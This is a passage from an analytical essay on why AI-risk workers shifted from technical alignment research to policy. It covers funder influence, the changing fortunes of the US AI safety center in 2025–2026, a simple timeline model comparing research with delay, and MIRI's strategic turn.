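
Competition with China also gave people worried about AI risk a specific reason to work in Washington. 80,000 Hours feared that governments and companies would neglect safety to get ahead, and thought officials could encourage or prevent such a race.

Early security interest in AI explains CSET well, since its intended readers were officials who already wanted to understand AI. It explains less well Brundage's 2017 advice to work on highly capable future systems. A defense official who wanted better drones might hire an AI expert, but had little reason to pay for a study of how to keep superhuman systems under control.

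Funders also helped create the later demand. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said that its grantee the Center for AI Safety had organized the statement on extinction risk, and that other grantees had contributed to the British summit and the US executive order. It called its role in the year's events "sometimes modest", though funders have an incentive to claim credit in an annual review. If the claim is even partly right, some of the government jobs that appeared after 2023 were a delayed result of earlier grants, and government demand was not fully independent of philanthropy. Without those grants, ChatGPT would surely still have attracted politicians' attention, but they might have focused more on jobs or misinformation and less on extinction.

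### After the American reversal

In January 2025 President Trump repealed Biden's executive order. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to IFP, he directed it to focus more on national security and foreign AI. Applications, vacancies and recommendations should have fallen if federal demand had been driving people into policy.

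Applications to GovAI nearly doubled in 2025, and Horizon expected its largest cohort in 2026. Horizon's size depends on its donors, so GovAI's applications are better evidence of interest in policy. However, GovAI began in Britain and does not report how many applicants wanted to work in the United States. There is no yearly count of policy job vacancies after 2024.

Career advice changed only a little. 80,000 Hours still recommends AI policy work in the US government, and cites a poll in which 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. It also recommends state governments, which move faster than the federal government and have less competition for jobs, though a federal law could override state laws. It expects the most influential state posts to be in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. On the 80,000 Hours job board, *European Union, AI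 Office* lists the office among places that could be particularly promising. None of this shows that anyone moved from federal work to the states or Europe, though both were options for people who wanted to.

80,000 Hours warns that many federal jobs are partisan, and that a past donation to one party can shut a person out of political appointments while the other party holds the White House. A change of administration can therefore close jobs to some policy specialists even if the government still wants as many specialists overall.

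US government demand did not disappear in 2025, so that year is a weaker test than it seems. That July the administration published an AI Action Plan that recommended, but did not legally require, a long list of tasks for the renamed center, including recruiting experts, testing models and monitoring foreign AI. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a notice from the center's parent agency, NIST, invited AI experts to come forward. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the center could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

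Interest then grew because of what new models could do. IFP describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as markedly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks autonomously. In the days after their release, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a meeting. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Later that month, a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

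Few federal jobs followed. The administration had asked for $27 million for the center for 2027, up from about $15 million in 2026, but it did so before the two models were released. IFP estimated that the center needed at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks, and that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. IFP was campaigning for a larger budget and had reason to choose striking comparisons. Its estimate of staff costs, about $350,000 a year for each technical employee including overhead, is more useful here. At that rate, the center's $10 million appropriation would pay for fewer than 30 people. The center could have employed only a tiny fraction of the people applying for governance fellowships, so its problems should have had little direct effect on them.

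The center also became a less attractive place to work. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. By November it had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that a new director lost the job within days in April and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff were now also supposed to report informally to the White House. Critics feared political interference, though others thought the connection might bring the center more money.

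Policy careers evidently kept their appeal despite a hostile turn in Washington. This counts against the idea that people were simply following the US executive branch, but less against a broader demand explanation that includes Congress, the states, Britain and the EU. MIRI (2025) reported that its conversations with policymakers felt more productive than they had a year earlier, and that several members of Congress said a book by its leaders had influenced their thinking. MIRI was asking for donations at the time, so it had reason to emphasize good news.

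### How beliefs about AI can favor policy

People can also turn to policy because their beliefs about AI have changed, even if the theory of impact for policy work is no easier to state than before. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a reliable way to make advanced AI safe, and must find it before anyone builds a dangerous system. If they have *T* years, their chance of succeeding is 1 − 0.95^*T*. More research might raise the yearly chance to 6%, while a policy might delay the dangerous system by five years.

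| | Dangerous AI in 20 years | Dangerous AI in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without help | 64% | 23% |
| With more research | 71% | 27% |
| With a five-year delay | 72% | 40% |

If dangerous AI is 20 years away, the research and the delay are each worth about seven or eight percentage points. If it is five years away, the delay is worth about 17 points and the research only four. Someone who came to expect dangerous AI much sooner would therefore have a strong reason to switch to policy, even if neither proposal had become easier to explain.

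The calculation assumes that the policy succeeds. If advocates had only a one-in-five chance of securing the delay, trying to secure it would be worth about 3.5 points with five years left, slightly less than the research. Short timelines also make it harder to pass a law, negotiate a treaty or rise to a senior government job in time. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for policy work mainly for people who already have influence or can get it quickly.

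A pessimist about alignment has little reason to work on modest rules that buy a few years, but a strong reason to seek a very long halt. If the yearly chance of success is 1% rather than 5%, a five-year delay raises the overall chance only from about 5% to 10%, while a 50-year delay would raise it to 42%. One reader of MIRI's strategy announcement similarly objected that a temporary pause would only postpone disaster if alignment was close to hopeless.

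Concern about misuse is also a reason to work on policy, because governments can restrict access to a dangerous model or require better security. But companies need technical safeguards to detect and refuse dangerous requests, so this concern creates work for engineers too.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same news about AI. Coefficient Giving concluded that advances in AI had raised the returns to technical safety research, while 80,000 Hours gave changed views of the risk as one reason for ranking governance first in 2024. Changed views explain a shift toward policy only among people who took them as a reason to favor policy. They also explain little about the earliest advice, since Brundage recommended policy in 2017 mostly because so few people worked on it.

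### Why MIRI gave up its focus on research

MIRI is a useful case for studying changed beliefs largely apart from funders' wishes, because it has explained its decisions in detail and had money in reserve. It has also changed course before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He later decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to what became known as alignment.

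In 2017 MIRI began a new line of alignment research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 one of its leaders, Nate Soares, wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI scaled back its research and spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It shifted toward policy and communications in 2023 and announced the new strategy in January 2024.

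Bourgon gave two main reasons in the announcement. MIRI had grown even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its public outreach had gone better than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they had anticipated. In a poll that fall, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky had called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

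MIRI's leaders gave up on their main research program two years before ChatGPT, but they didn't turn to policy until politicians and the public began to pay attention to the danger. Until then, they had placed more hope in alignment research than in an international agreement, despite seeing little progress. Changed beliefs can explain why MIRI moved away from research, but its turn to policy also depended on this new attention.

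MIRI's choice of goal is consistent with pessimism. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expresses relatively more hope for agreements between governments to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time". Bourgon conceded that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less promising.

Pressure from funders is a weak explanation for MIRI's move to policy work. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and it did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would fund policy work. If it had changed direction to please its donors, it would presumably have had a better idea of what they wanted.

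One point in the update supports the impact-story explanation. MIRI called the basic case for its new strategy "a lot simpler and less technical" than the case for its old one, and thought this might make it easier to raise money. This is close to the claim that governance grew because people could explain it more easily. But MIRI wrote the update more than a year after it had begun to change course, and it thought fundraising could just as well become harder.

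A year later MIRI tried to raise $6 million. It received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a little over half of its goal. This one appeal is limited evidence of how well MIRI could raise money with a simpler argument, because the target was ambitious and some donors may have disagreed with an international halt to AI development. Nobody knows whether an appeal for alignment research would have raised more.

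MIRI also resisted giving donors a neat theory of impact. In a comment on the fundraiser, it wrote that it wanted the freedom to try unusual ideas, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. It hoped to avoid "the trap of focusing only on clearly legible short chains" of cause and effect. If the impact-story explanation were right about MIRI, those short chains should have been part of what drew it to policy.

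The move did take resources away from technical safety. By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff and supported only a small amount of alignment research. Some of its remaining research is technical AI governance, such as studying whether governments could monitor the computing power used to train advanced models. In 2025 its researchers helped draft a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence and worked on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act.

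One reader of the strategy announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". The reader offered no evidence, and MIRI has not reported how many outsiders followed its example. Some MIRI staff also disagreed with the change. In a note to the announcement, one argued that research was still what MIRI did best, and that technical work on safety standards would persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. This person expected influencing AI companies over the next one to three years to achieve more than new regulation.
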